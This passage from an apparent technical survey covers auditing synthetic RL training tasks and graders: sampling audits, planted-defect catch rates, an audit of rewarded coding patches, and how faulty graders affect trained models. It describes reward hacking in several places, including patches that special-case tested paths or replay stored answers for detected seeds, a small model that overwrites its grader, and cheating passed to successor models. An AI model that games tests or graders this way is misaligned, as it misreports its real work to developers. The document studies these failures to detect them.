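However, comparing tasks one pair at a time can't rule out an effect on benchmark scores. In the MuSR experiment, training on half the benchmark raised scores on the other half by about 20 points, although none of the training stories duplicated those puzzles. A builder that imitates a benchmark's style closely enough could have the same effect without copying any item.

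Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If only the first score rises, the model may have learned that benchmark's particular kind of problem. Ovadia and colleagues suggest using private benchmarks and ones that separate training and test material by date. Most of their own benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they kept such questions out of their synthetic data. This let them train the model on the subject without also training it on the test format.

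## Auditing the tasks that passed every check

A defective task that passes every check gets the same results as a sound one, so the checks can't show how many defective tasks remain. To estimate the number, a developer has to examine the tasks that passed another way, or test the checks on deliberately planted defects.

### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct method is to draw tasks at random from the finished dataset and have people review them thoroughly. If a share *p* of the tasks is defective, *n* sampled tasks are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest defect rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is

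*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

If a developer finds no defects in 150 sampled tasks, they can be 95% confident, by the statistical rule of three, that the defect rate is below about 2%. This bound is nearly the same for a pool of ten thousand tasks as for a pool of a million, so the sample doesn't need to grow with the dataset.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every defect. If they notice only a share *s*, the bound rises to 3 / (*ns*). Mohl and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated how many records of attempts to check in a benchmark. They assumed that people detect 80% of flaws and a model-based scanner detects 50%. Ruling out a flaw rate above 5% then takes about 75 clean records read by people, or 120 read by a scanner. The table extends the calculation to lower rates.

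| Rate to rule out | Reviewers notice every defect | Reviewers notice 80% | Reviewers notice 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 5% | 60 | 75 | 120 |
| Above 2% | 150 | 188 | 300 |
| Above 1% | 300 | 375 | 600 |

If the sample contains defects, the audit gives an estimated defect rate with a margin of error. For example, three defects in 150 tasks suggest a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 5.7%.

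Auditing a second random sample, drawn from the discarded tasks, shows roughly how many of those were sound. With both samples, the developer can estimate the catch rate and the loss rate as well as the residual defect rate.

Auditing mainly takes people's time. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, for example. The developer also needs a fresh sample after changing the checks. X-Coder's developers added a rule after finding wrong outputs in about 19 of 150 tasks, but they can't use the same 150 tasks to measure how well the rule works on the rest.

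### What human reviewers have checked

In *NexForge*, Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026) used models to build terminal and office tasks, then inspected 100 task packages by hand. They rated each package from 1 to 5 on whether the instruction was clear, the materials were complete, the workspace ran, the difficulty was right and the solution stayed hidden. Most packages scored at least 4, and none scored below 3.

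For a random sample of 100, the rule of three would put the share of packages scoring below 3 at under 3%. However, the inspection appears to have included packages from stripped-down versions of the pipeline, so fewer than 100 may have come from the main datasets. NexForge uses these tasks to collect demonstrations for other models to imitate, so they have no graders, and the audit could not measure false accepts or false rejects.

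Reviewing packages one at a time can also miss a fault in the whole collection. One stripped-down version of NexForge did not control the mix of task types. Its packages scored well individually, but together they were only as varied as a set with about three equally common types, compared with six for the full pipeline. A model trained on them solved 40.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, against 43.8% for a model trained on the full pipeline's packages, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

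According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used a judging agent to apply more than 15 quality checks to each terminal task. Expert annotators measured how well the checks worked and looked for verdicts that didn't match what a check was meant to find, and Reflection then revised the checks' definitions. The description gives no catch or loss rates, so it supports the method but not any particular estimate of how many flawed tasks passed.

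Outside review matters more when the builder can keep revising a task until it passes the checks. In Reflection's synthetic pipeline, the agent that writes a terminal task has up to ten rounds to get it past the judge and the fixed rules. Suppose a defective draft has a 20% chance of passing in any one round, and the agent rewords it each time without fixing the defect. If the rounds are independent, the draft has an 89% chance of passing within ten rounds. An audit should therefore use reviewers or tests that the builder did not have to satisfy.

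### Planting known defects

A developer can add known defects to tasks that people have confirmed as sound, then run the whole screen on them. For the Git merge task, the defects could include a container without pytest, a grader that ignores the logging feature and a test that requires the functions in a particular order. If the screen discards 80 of 100 of these defective tasks, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%.

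This rate also gives an estimate of what the screen missed in the real dataset. If it discarded *F* truly defective tasks and has a catch rate of *c*, then

defective tasks remaining ≈ *F*(1 − *c*) / *c*

If the screen catches 80% of defective tasks and has discarded 1,000 of them, about 250 remain. *F* must exclude sound tasks that the screen discarded by mistake, so the developer still has to review a sample of the discards.

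The weak point is the assumption that planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones. SpecGuard detected 57% of planted contradictions between instructions and tests, but only nine of 22 natural ones (41%). If the true catch rate in the example were 60%, about 667 defective tasks would remain instead of 250. Catch rates also differ between kinds of defect, so it makes sense to plant and count each kind separately, although this can't measure the catch rate for kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

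Mohl and colleagues planted flaws because natural records contained few clear ones. They developed their scanners on these flaws but tested the finished scanners only on unaltered benchmarks, and people judged the results. Scanners therefore got no credit for recognising the style of the planted flaws.

### Testing attempts that already earned the reward

Attempts that passed a task's tests can show what the tests fail to catch. Rajan audited 5,016 such attempts at SWE-smith tasks, which were made by deliberately breaking working code. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained to imitate these attempts. The tests still acted as a reward, because only attempts that passed them entered the training data.

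The audit had four steps:

1. Rajan extracted the submitted patch from 3,973 attempts and compared its text with the reference solution. 280 patches matched and 3,693 differed.
2. From 12 code projects, Rajan took one differing patch per task, 912 in all, and managed to test 876 of them.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that ran the changed code on new inputs, and marked which inputs the instruction described. Running each script on both the patch and the reference solution gave a clear comparison for 873 patches.
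4. If a patch differed from the reference on a described input, Opus read the instruction, both patches and the results. It then judged whether the patch was a wrong fix.

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same as the reference on every input | 343 | 39.3% |
| Differs only on inputs the instruction doesn't describe | 361 | 41.4% |
| Differs on a described input, but harmlessly | 91 | 10.4% |
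| Differs on a described input, verdict unclear | 18 | 2.1% |
| Wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The last three rows add up to the 169 patches (19.4%) in the earlier kappa example.

Some of the 60 wrong fixes were plainly written for the tests. One patch made an exception for the exact path a test checked. Another detected the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Other fixes were incomplete or harmful, such as one that stopped a login service from requiring a secure connection.

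The 6.9% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.4% to 8.7%, which covers sampling error but not mistakes by the reviewing model. The figure is 6.4% if it includes only patches that both Opus and Sonnet 5.5 marked wrong, and 10.5% if it includes every patch that either model marked wrong. A fresh copy of Opus reviewed 40 of the cases and matched the first review on 90% of them.

Models from the same family wrote the test scripts and made all the final judgments, so they may make the same mistakes and agree on a wrong answer. The reviews also left out the 361 patches that differed only on other inputs. Some of those patches may have broken behaviour that was implicit in the instruction.

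Rajan repeated the audit on two datasets whose tasks come from real code changes. The R2E-Gym audit covered five projects. For Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of recorded attempts published by NVIDIA, Rajan sampled 400 rewarded attempts, one per task, from 229 projects.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym | Open-SWE-Traces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source of the defects to fix | Deliberately broken code | Real code changes | Real code changes |
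| Patches with a clear comparison | 873 | 485 | 384 |
| Judged to be wrong fixes | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) | 9 (2.3%) |
| Cost of model calls | $45.88 | $26.75 | $2.51 |

In R2E-Gym, 81 patches (16.7%) differed from the reference on a described input. Fifty-nine percent differed only on other inputs, a larger share than in SWE-smith. This makes sense because a real change can often be written in several valid ways, while the reference solution in SWE-smith restores the original code. A second review confirmed 25 of the 26 wrong fixes.

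The lower rate for Open-SWE-Traces doesn't establish that its graders are better, because the audits used different methods. In the Open-SWE-Traces audit, a patch went to a stricter final review only if two models judged it wrong. Eight patches that only one model judged wrong never reached that review, and counting all eight would raise the rate from 2.3% to 4.4%. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym audits excluded patches that matched the reference. If the tested projects are typical, counting those patches as correct would lower the rates to about 6.4% for SWE-smith and 4.6% for R2E-Gym.

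Seven of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete or damaged something else. The other two came from tasks with a more basic fault. In both, the original programmers had combined the requested fix with unrelated work, and the tests checked only the unrelated work, so a solver could ignore the instruction and still earn full reward.

The rule for confirming a wrong fix can greatly change how many passing patches an audit counts as wrong. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from five leading models with the references in DeepSWE 1.1, a public coding benchmark. Of these, 542 (40.3%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instruction, but after two rounds of model review only 12 (0.9%) counted as wrong, a figure Rajan treats as a minimum. TestJack, an auditing tool that writes new tests for requirements a patch may have violated, rejected 43.5%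 of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts, so the confirmation rule may not explain the whole gap.

### Why these are not shares of defective tasks

The 6.9% figure is the share of the tested rewarded patches that are wrong, and it depends on both the graders and the solver. It would be about 6.9% if 30% of the tasks had graders that accept some wrong fix and 23% of the rewarded patches on those tasks were wrong, or if only 7% of the tasks had such graders but nearly all the rewarded patches on them were wrong.

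Rajan tested one patch per task, so if the reviews are right, the 60 wrong fixes imply that at least 60 of the 873 tasks have a grader that accepts a wrong fix. The other graders could have the same fault, since passing a correct patch doesn't show that a grader would reject a wrong one. Attackers search for such faults, which is one reason the hackability rates they find can be much higher.

The audit also can't find false rejects, because the data contains only attempts that passed. A developer with access to the failed attempts could run the same comparison on them and review any task where a failed patch behaves like the reference on every new input. During training, Reflection also looked for identical or very similar patches that received different grades. This check can reveal an unreliable grader without needing a reference solution.

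### Ten thousand tasks through a sequence of checks

The following invented example shows how a sequence of checks could leave many defective tasks in a dataset. Each of 10,000 candidate tasks is either sound or has one kind of defect. A task stays only if it passes every check.

| Kind of task | Candidates | Share removed | Removed | Left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 6,500 | 10% | 650 | 5,850 |
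| Unsolvable | 1,500 | 100% | 1,500 | 0 |
| Falsely rejects correct work | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Falsely accepts wrong work | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 3,150 | 6,850 |

The checks remove 2,500 of the 3,500 defective tasks (71%). Of the 6,850 tasks that remain, 1,000 (14.6%) are defective, compared with 35% at the start. The checks also remove every unsolvable task, so all the remaining tasks can give a reward, which may make the dataset look better than it is.

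The 40% for false rejects comes from the SWE-Gym study, where dropping never-solved tasks removed that share of the training set. The next table varies this assumption and keeps the others fixed. The 89% in the last row is the catch rate Aggarwal and Hu measured on clear cases when they had two models compare the tests with the instruction.

| False rejecters removed | Tasks left | Defective tasks left | Residual defect rate |
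|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7,250 | 1,400 | 19.3% |
| 40% | 6,850 | 1,000 | 14.6% |
| 60% | 6,650 | 800 | 12.0% |
| 89% | 6,360 | 510 | 8.0% |

Even a perfect check for false rejects would leave a defect rate of 6.4%, because the 400 tasks that accept wrong work would remain.

A random audit of 150 of the 6,850 tasks would find about 22 defective ones if the reviewers caught every defect. The 95% confidence interval for the defect rate would run from about 10% to 21%. That is narrow enough to show that the dataset has a serious problem, but too wide to distinguish the 14.6% row from the 12.0% row.

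The 10% loss of sound tasks is also an assumption, and strict rules can easily discard more. In one review of its code tasks, Reflection applied three criteria with three model calls each, and a single valid negative verdict rejected the task. If each of the nine calls wrongly rejected 3% of sound tasks, and their errors were independent, the review would discard 24% of the sound tasks. The loss would be smaller if the calls tended to wrongly reject the same tasks.

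### Which check to run first

If every check gives the same verdict whatever ran before it, the order doesn't change which tasks survive. It does change the cost, because later checks run on fewer tasks. Suppose check A costs *k*ₐ per task and discards a share *q*ₐ, while check B costs *k*ᵦ and discards a share *q*ᵦ. If the two discard tasks independently, running A first costs

*k*ₐ + (1 − *q*ₐ)*k*ᵦ

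per candidate. Comparing this with the cost of the opposite order shows that A should go first if

*k*ₐ / *q*ₐ < *k*ᵦ / *q*ᵦ

The developer should therefore start with the check that uses the fewest resources per discarded task. A check that uses few resources but discards almost nothing may belong after one that uses slightly more and discards many tasks. The reference and untouched runs usually belong near the start, since they need no model calls and removed a sixth of the tasks in the four datasets that Prime Intellect screened.

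The table applies this to the 10,000 tasks, using invented prices. The model review and the attacking agent each account for half of the 650 sound tasks lost.

| Check | Price per task | Tasks removed | Cost if run in this order | Cost in reverse order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference and untouched runs | $0.01 | 1,500 | $100 | $84 |
| Model review of instruction and tests | $0.10 | 725 | $850 | $908 |
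| Attacking agent | $1.50 | 925 | $11,663 | $15,000 |
| Total | | 3,150 | $12,613 | $15,991 |

Running the cheap checks first saves about a fifth of the cost and leaves the same 6,850 tasks. Real prices vary widely. Rajan's first attacker wrote patches for 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks for $1.43, or about three cents per task, while an agent that explores a sandbox for an hour would cost far more.

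Reflection's account of its terminal tasks follows a similar order. It starts with fixed rules, which require that the container image builds, the reference solution earns full reward in all five of its runs, and a script that does nothing earns 0 in all five of its runs. It then covers the judging agent's quality checks, attempts by a strong solver, and attacks by an adversarial agent.

Some checks should be exceptions to the least-effort-first order. The audit of shared grading code should come before attacks on individual tasks, even if it takes more effort, and the comparison of commit identifiers with a benchmark can come first. Any repair to a grader requires repeating the reference and untouched runs, even if the task passed them earlier.

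The price of screening also excludes the cost of replacing sound tasks that the checks reject. In the example, replacing the 650 lost tasks would cost $650 if a builder model could write each one for a dollar. At $200 each, the lowest typical price that Barber and Denain heard, replacing them would cost $130,000, about ten times as much as the screening. A developer who pays such prices should have a person review flagged tasks before discarding them.

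## What surviving defects do to the trained model

How clean a dataset needs to be depends mostly on which defects remain. A model can learn from a grader that makes many random mistakes. But if the grader consistently rewards one kind of wrong answer, the model may learn to give that kind of answer every time, even if it rarely did so at first.

### Random errors, false rejects and learnable false accepts

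In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on generated sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answers, so the researchers could add one kind of grading error at a time and track true accuracy separately from the reward. The percentages in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*. With a correct grader, the model reached 85.6% accuracy.

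| Grading error | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some rewards at random | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

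A consistent false reject does limited damage if the model can do the same correct work in another form, but it can still teach the model a strange habit. In one case, the grader rejected correct answers in English, so the model learned to answer in Chinese.

A learnable false accept gives the model an easier way to earn the reward. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the model added the word and otherwise did the arithmetic much as before, but the reward gave it little incentive to improve. When "python" earned the reward, the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

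A grader's error rate before training does little to predict which of these outcomes will occur. One grader accepted answers close to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer because the model had learned to get close. When another grader accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value, the model's accuracy collapsed. When it accepted them on both sides, its error rate was higher, but accuracy only stopped improving.

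The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A correct grader at every tenth step turned the early stops into delays, but preventing a collapse required a correct grader at every second step.

### How much random error training can tolerate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for random errors. Suppose that the grader accepts a share *a* of wrong attempts and rejects a share *b* of correct ones. A correct attempt then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

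*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is *J*/*σ*, where *J* is the average gap in reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes correct attempts more likely if *J* is positive and wrong attempts more likely if *J* is negative. If *J* is zero, training has no consistent direction.

For example, a grader that accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.7. Rad and colleagues tested this case and others by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. The model solved 12.8% of separate test problems before training.

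| Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In theory, every positive *J* leads to the same final accuracy, and a lower *J* only slows training. At a *J* of 0.5, training would need about twice as many steps. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too few to test this prediction. Many training recipes penalize a model for moving far from its starting version. With that penalty, the theory predicts that a lower *J* leaves the model permanently less accurate.

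The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 show that false accepts do more harm than false rejects. If about 13% of attempts are correct and the grader makes only false rejects, every reward still goes to correct work. If it instead accepts 70% of wrong attempts, only about 17% of rewards go to correct work.

An average over a whole dataset can understate the harm from faulty graders, because each one repeats the same mistake rather than making random errors. In the invented dataset from the previous section, 14.6% of the surviving tasks were defective. If its 600 over-strict graders reject 80% of correct attempts and its 400 loose ones accept half of wrong attempts, the average *J* is still about 0.90. By the condition above, which doesn't account for these repeated mistakes, training would hardly suffer.

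A wrong answer key is an extreme case because the grader rejects every correct answer to that problem, so *b* is 1. If 40% of the wrong attempts match the key, *a* is 0.4 and *J* is −0.4. Training on the problem then pushes the model towards the wrong answer, however many good problems the training set contains.

### Two studies of wrong answer keys

Two papers appear to disagree about how much wrong answer keys harm the trained model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found little harm in most settings when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found harm at every error rate they tested.

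Zhu and Kang were responding to earlier claims of robustness, including a report that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. They checked that dataset and found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and other answers were correct but in a different format. They excluded 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

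After training on the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower on three groups of mathematics benchmarks than it did after training with correct answer keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

The table compares the experiments.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Zhu and Kang, database queries |
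|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters |
| Source of wrong keys | The model's most common wrong answer | Wrong answers from the same model | Mistakes by human annotators |
| Share of wrong keys | Up to 90% | 10% to 100% | 62% |
| Result | Close to clean training up to 30% in most settings | Loss of 1.5 points at 10%, rising to 9.8 at 100% | Loss of 5.7 to 12.1 points |

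The results are compatible at low levels, because a loss of 1.5 points is small enough to count as "close to clean training", although Zhu and Kang are right that it is still a loss.

When many answer keys are wrong, the papers mostly use different baselines. Rahman and colleagues report that Qwen models still improved on their starting point in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Zhu and Kang measure the shortfall from clean training. Even their model trained entirely on wrong keys beat its starting version when each had one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems than the starting version, by up to 6.1 points.

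The type of noise explains part of the wider disagreement. Gupta and Joshi point out that most claims of robustness come from experiments that flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes. The type of noise can't explain why Zhu and Kang's results differ from those of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own mistakes.

The effect of wrong answer keys depends on the model. Once half the keys were wrong, Llama models got worse at mathematics and science, and Qwen got worse at graph puzzles, which are rare in its earlier training data. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same regardless of the share of keys that was wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the keys, right or wrong.

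Qwen's results in mathematics may make wrong answer keys look less harmful than they are. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but helped Llama little or made it worse. The Qwen model could also complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before, so its score is a poor measure of what it learned from the rewards.

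The database results are closer to what a developer would face. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a human-made dataset of questions that the model answers by writing database queries, and corrected the 372 whose stored queries were wrong. The grader compares the results of the model's query and the stored one, so an error in the stored query can make it reject correct queries and reward ones that repeat the error. They then tested the models on a separate, corrected set, so errors in the benchmark can't explain the gap.

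Changing the training algorithm did not solve the problem. With half the mathematics answer keys wrong, models trained with five alternatives to the standard algorithm still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below those trained on clean data. One of the alternatives corrects for a known error rate, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. The correction assumes random errors, but a wrong key produces the same error on every attempt.

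Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as keys, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting version. Few attempts match a random key, but under the advantage formula, a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9, so a few lucky guesses may have had a large effect.

### Retraining with better graders

Models trained on audited SWE-Gym tasks or repaired synthetic websites were better than models trained on the originals, but those comparisons changed more than the grader. Two other studies kept the tasks the same and changed only the tests.

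Liu and colleagues took the 4,889 mined tasks with loose tests and added checks that rejected plausible but wrong patches. Each new check had to accept the reference solution and follow from the instruction or established public behaviour. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of 483 SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 updates. With the original tests, its best score in 350 updates was 55.5%. The untrained model solved 47.4%, so training only on loosely graded tasks still improved it. Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, so some of the gap could be chance.

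The same model reached 62.0% after training on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original instructions and tests. A later run on audited tasks from three datasets reached 65.0%, though its training settings also differed. A developer can therefore train a strong coding model on an imperfect dataset, and cleaning the data may improve the model further.

The second study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), found almost no effect. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of MBPP's short Python exercises. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task instead. Before running the experiment, Zhang fixed the main analysis and set the largest acceptable difference at 1.5 points.

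The model trained with the larger test suites scored 0.20 points higher on other tasks after 400 steps, with five runs of each version. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, which was within the limit. Doubling the number of steps did not increase the share of rewards that went to false accepts.

This is good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests don't always harm a model, but it is a weak test of larger harms. Both versions improved by only about two or three points on held-out MBPP tasks, so there was little improvement for the gaps in the original tests to reduce. The larger test suites also contained errors, so the experiment compared two imperfect graders. Of the 2,821 rewarded attempts that the larger suites rejected, 47.6% were wrong, while many of the others failed because of faulty tests or time limits.

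The kind of mistakes the model made may also explain the small effect. Before training, the model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, every task had loose tests, the work was much longer and the model improved far more, so a bad grader could do more damage.

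In both experiments, the weaker tests made training look more successful. Zhang's model received 8.37 points more reward with the original tests, and Liu and colleagues' model mastered more of its training tasks. Zhu and Kang's model received 149% more reward on wrong answer keys than on correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. A developer therefore needs some carefully checked tasks outside the training set to see whether the model is improving.

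Zhang also found a way to predict where false accepts would occur. Before training, the model attempted each task 16 times, and a program counted the attempts that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with false accepts during training. On the tasks this method flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false accepts.

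### When the model learns to cheat

A shortcut that works on many tasks is more dangerous than scattered gaps in tests, because each success makes the model more likely to use it again. Gupta and Joshi describe several experiments in which this happened. In one, a judging model scored phrases that introduce reasoning too highly, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

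Code graders can fail in the same way if the solver can change them. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, a small model, Phi-4-mini, learned to overwrite its grader. It eventually cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its first attempts at cheating failed and it briefly stopped trying, so a check early in training could have missed the behavior. Cheating returned most readily when honest rewards were scarce, which is another reason to remove tasks the model cannot solve honestly.

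Surviving defects may affect the model's behaviour beyond the training tasks. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments led to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. Zhang's results may not carry the same risk, because the wrong programs in that study looked like honest attempts. Rewarding a careless error may teach the model something very different from rewarding a deliberate attack on the grader, even when both earn the same reward.

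How many defects a developer can accept depends on whether the defects are unrelated or shared across tasks. A few hundred unrelated gaps in tests may slightly reduce the model's accuracy, but a single flaw in grading code shared by thousands of tasks could teach the model a general method of cheating, even if almost none of the rewards early in training come from that flaw.

### Models that build the next tasks

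A trained model may later write tasks and graders for its successor, or review another model's. If it has learned from flawed rewards to treat some wrong work as correct, it could put the same mistake into a reference solution and its tests, then miss it during review. The next model would learn from those tasks, and the error could spread further with each generation.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. The closest experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, is a study by Khalifa and colleagues of cheating inherited from training data. Six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

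Two of eight models also learned to cheat without seeing the examples, so the study does not clearly show that the examples made cheating more common. The examples may have made the result worse, since the true performance of those two models stopped improving but did not collapse. Removing examples that earned a reward without being correct prevented the inherited cheating. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's successful attempts should therefore check that those attempts are correct, even though a grader has already passed them.

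Some evidence also suggests that models have trouble reviewing their own mistakes. Zhang asked two leading models to judge programs they had written that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the larger suite. The models were only weakly able to recognize these errors, and even the best reviewer did much worse on them than on a weaker model's errors. The test was exploratory, covered only short Python programs, and did not establish whether the models missed the errors because the errors were their own or because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot.

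The collapse that Ye and colleagues observed came from training a model on its own majority answers, which is a shorter version of the same loop. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Building tasks for a later model leaves more chances to stop an error, especially where running the code can expose it. The risk is greater where the only check is review by another model. A developer could look for the loop by giving each new reviewing model the same planted defects, kept out of training. A drop in the catch rate from one generation to the next would be direct evidence of it.
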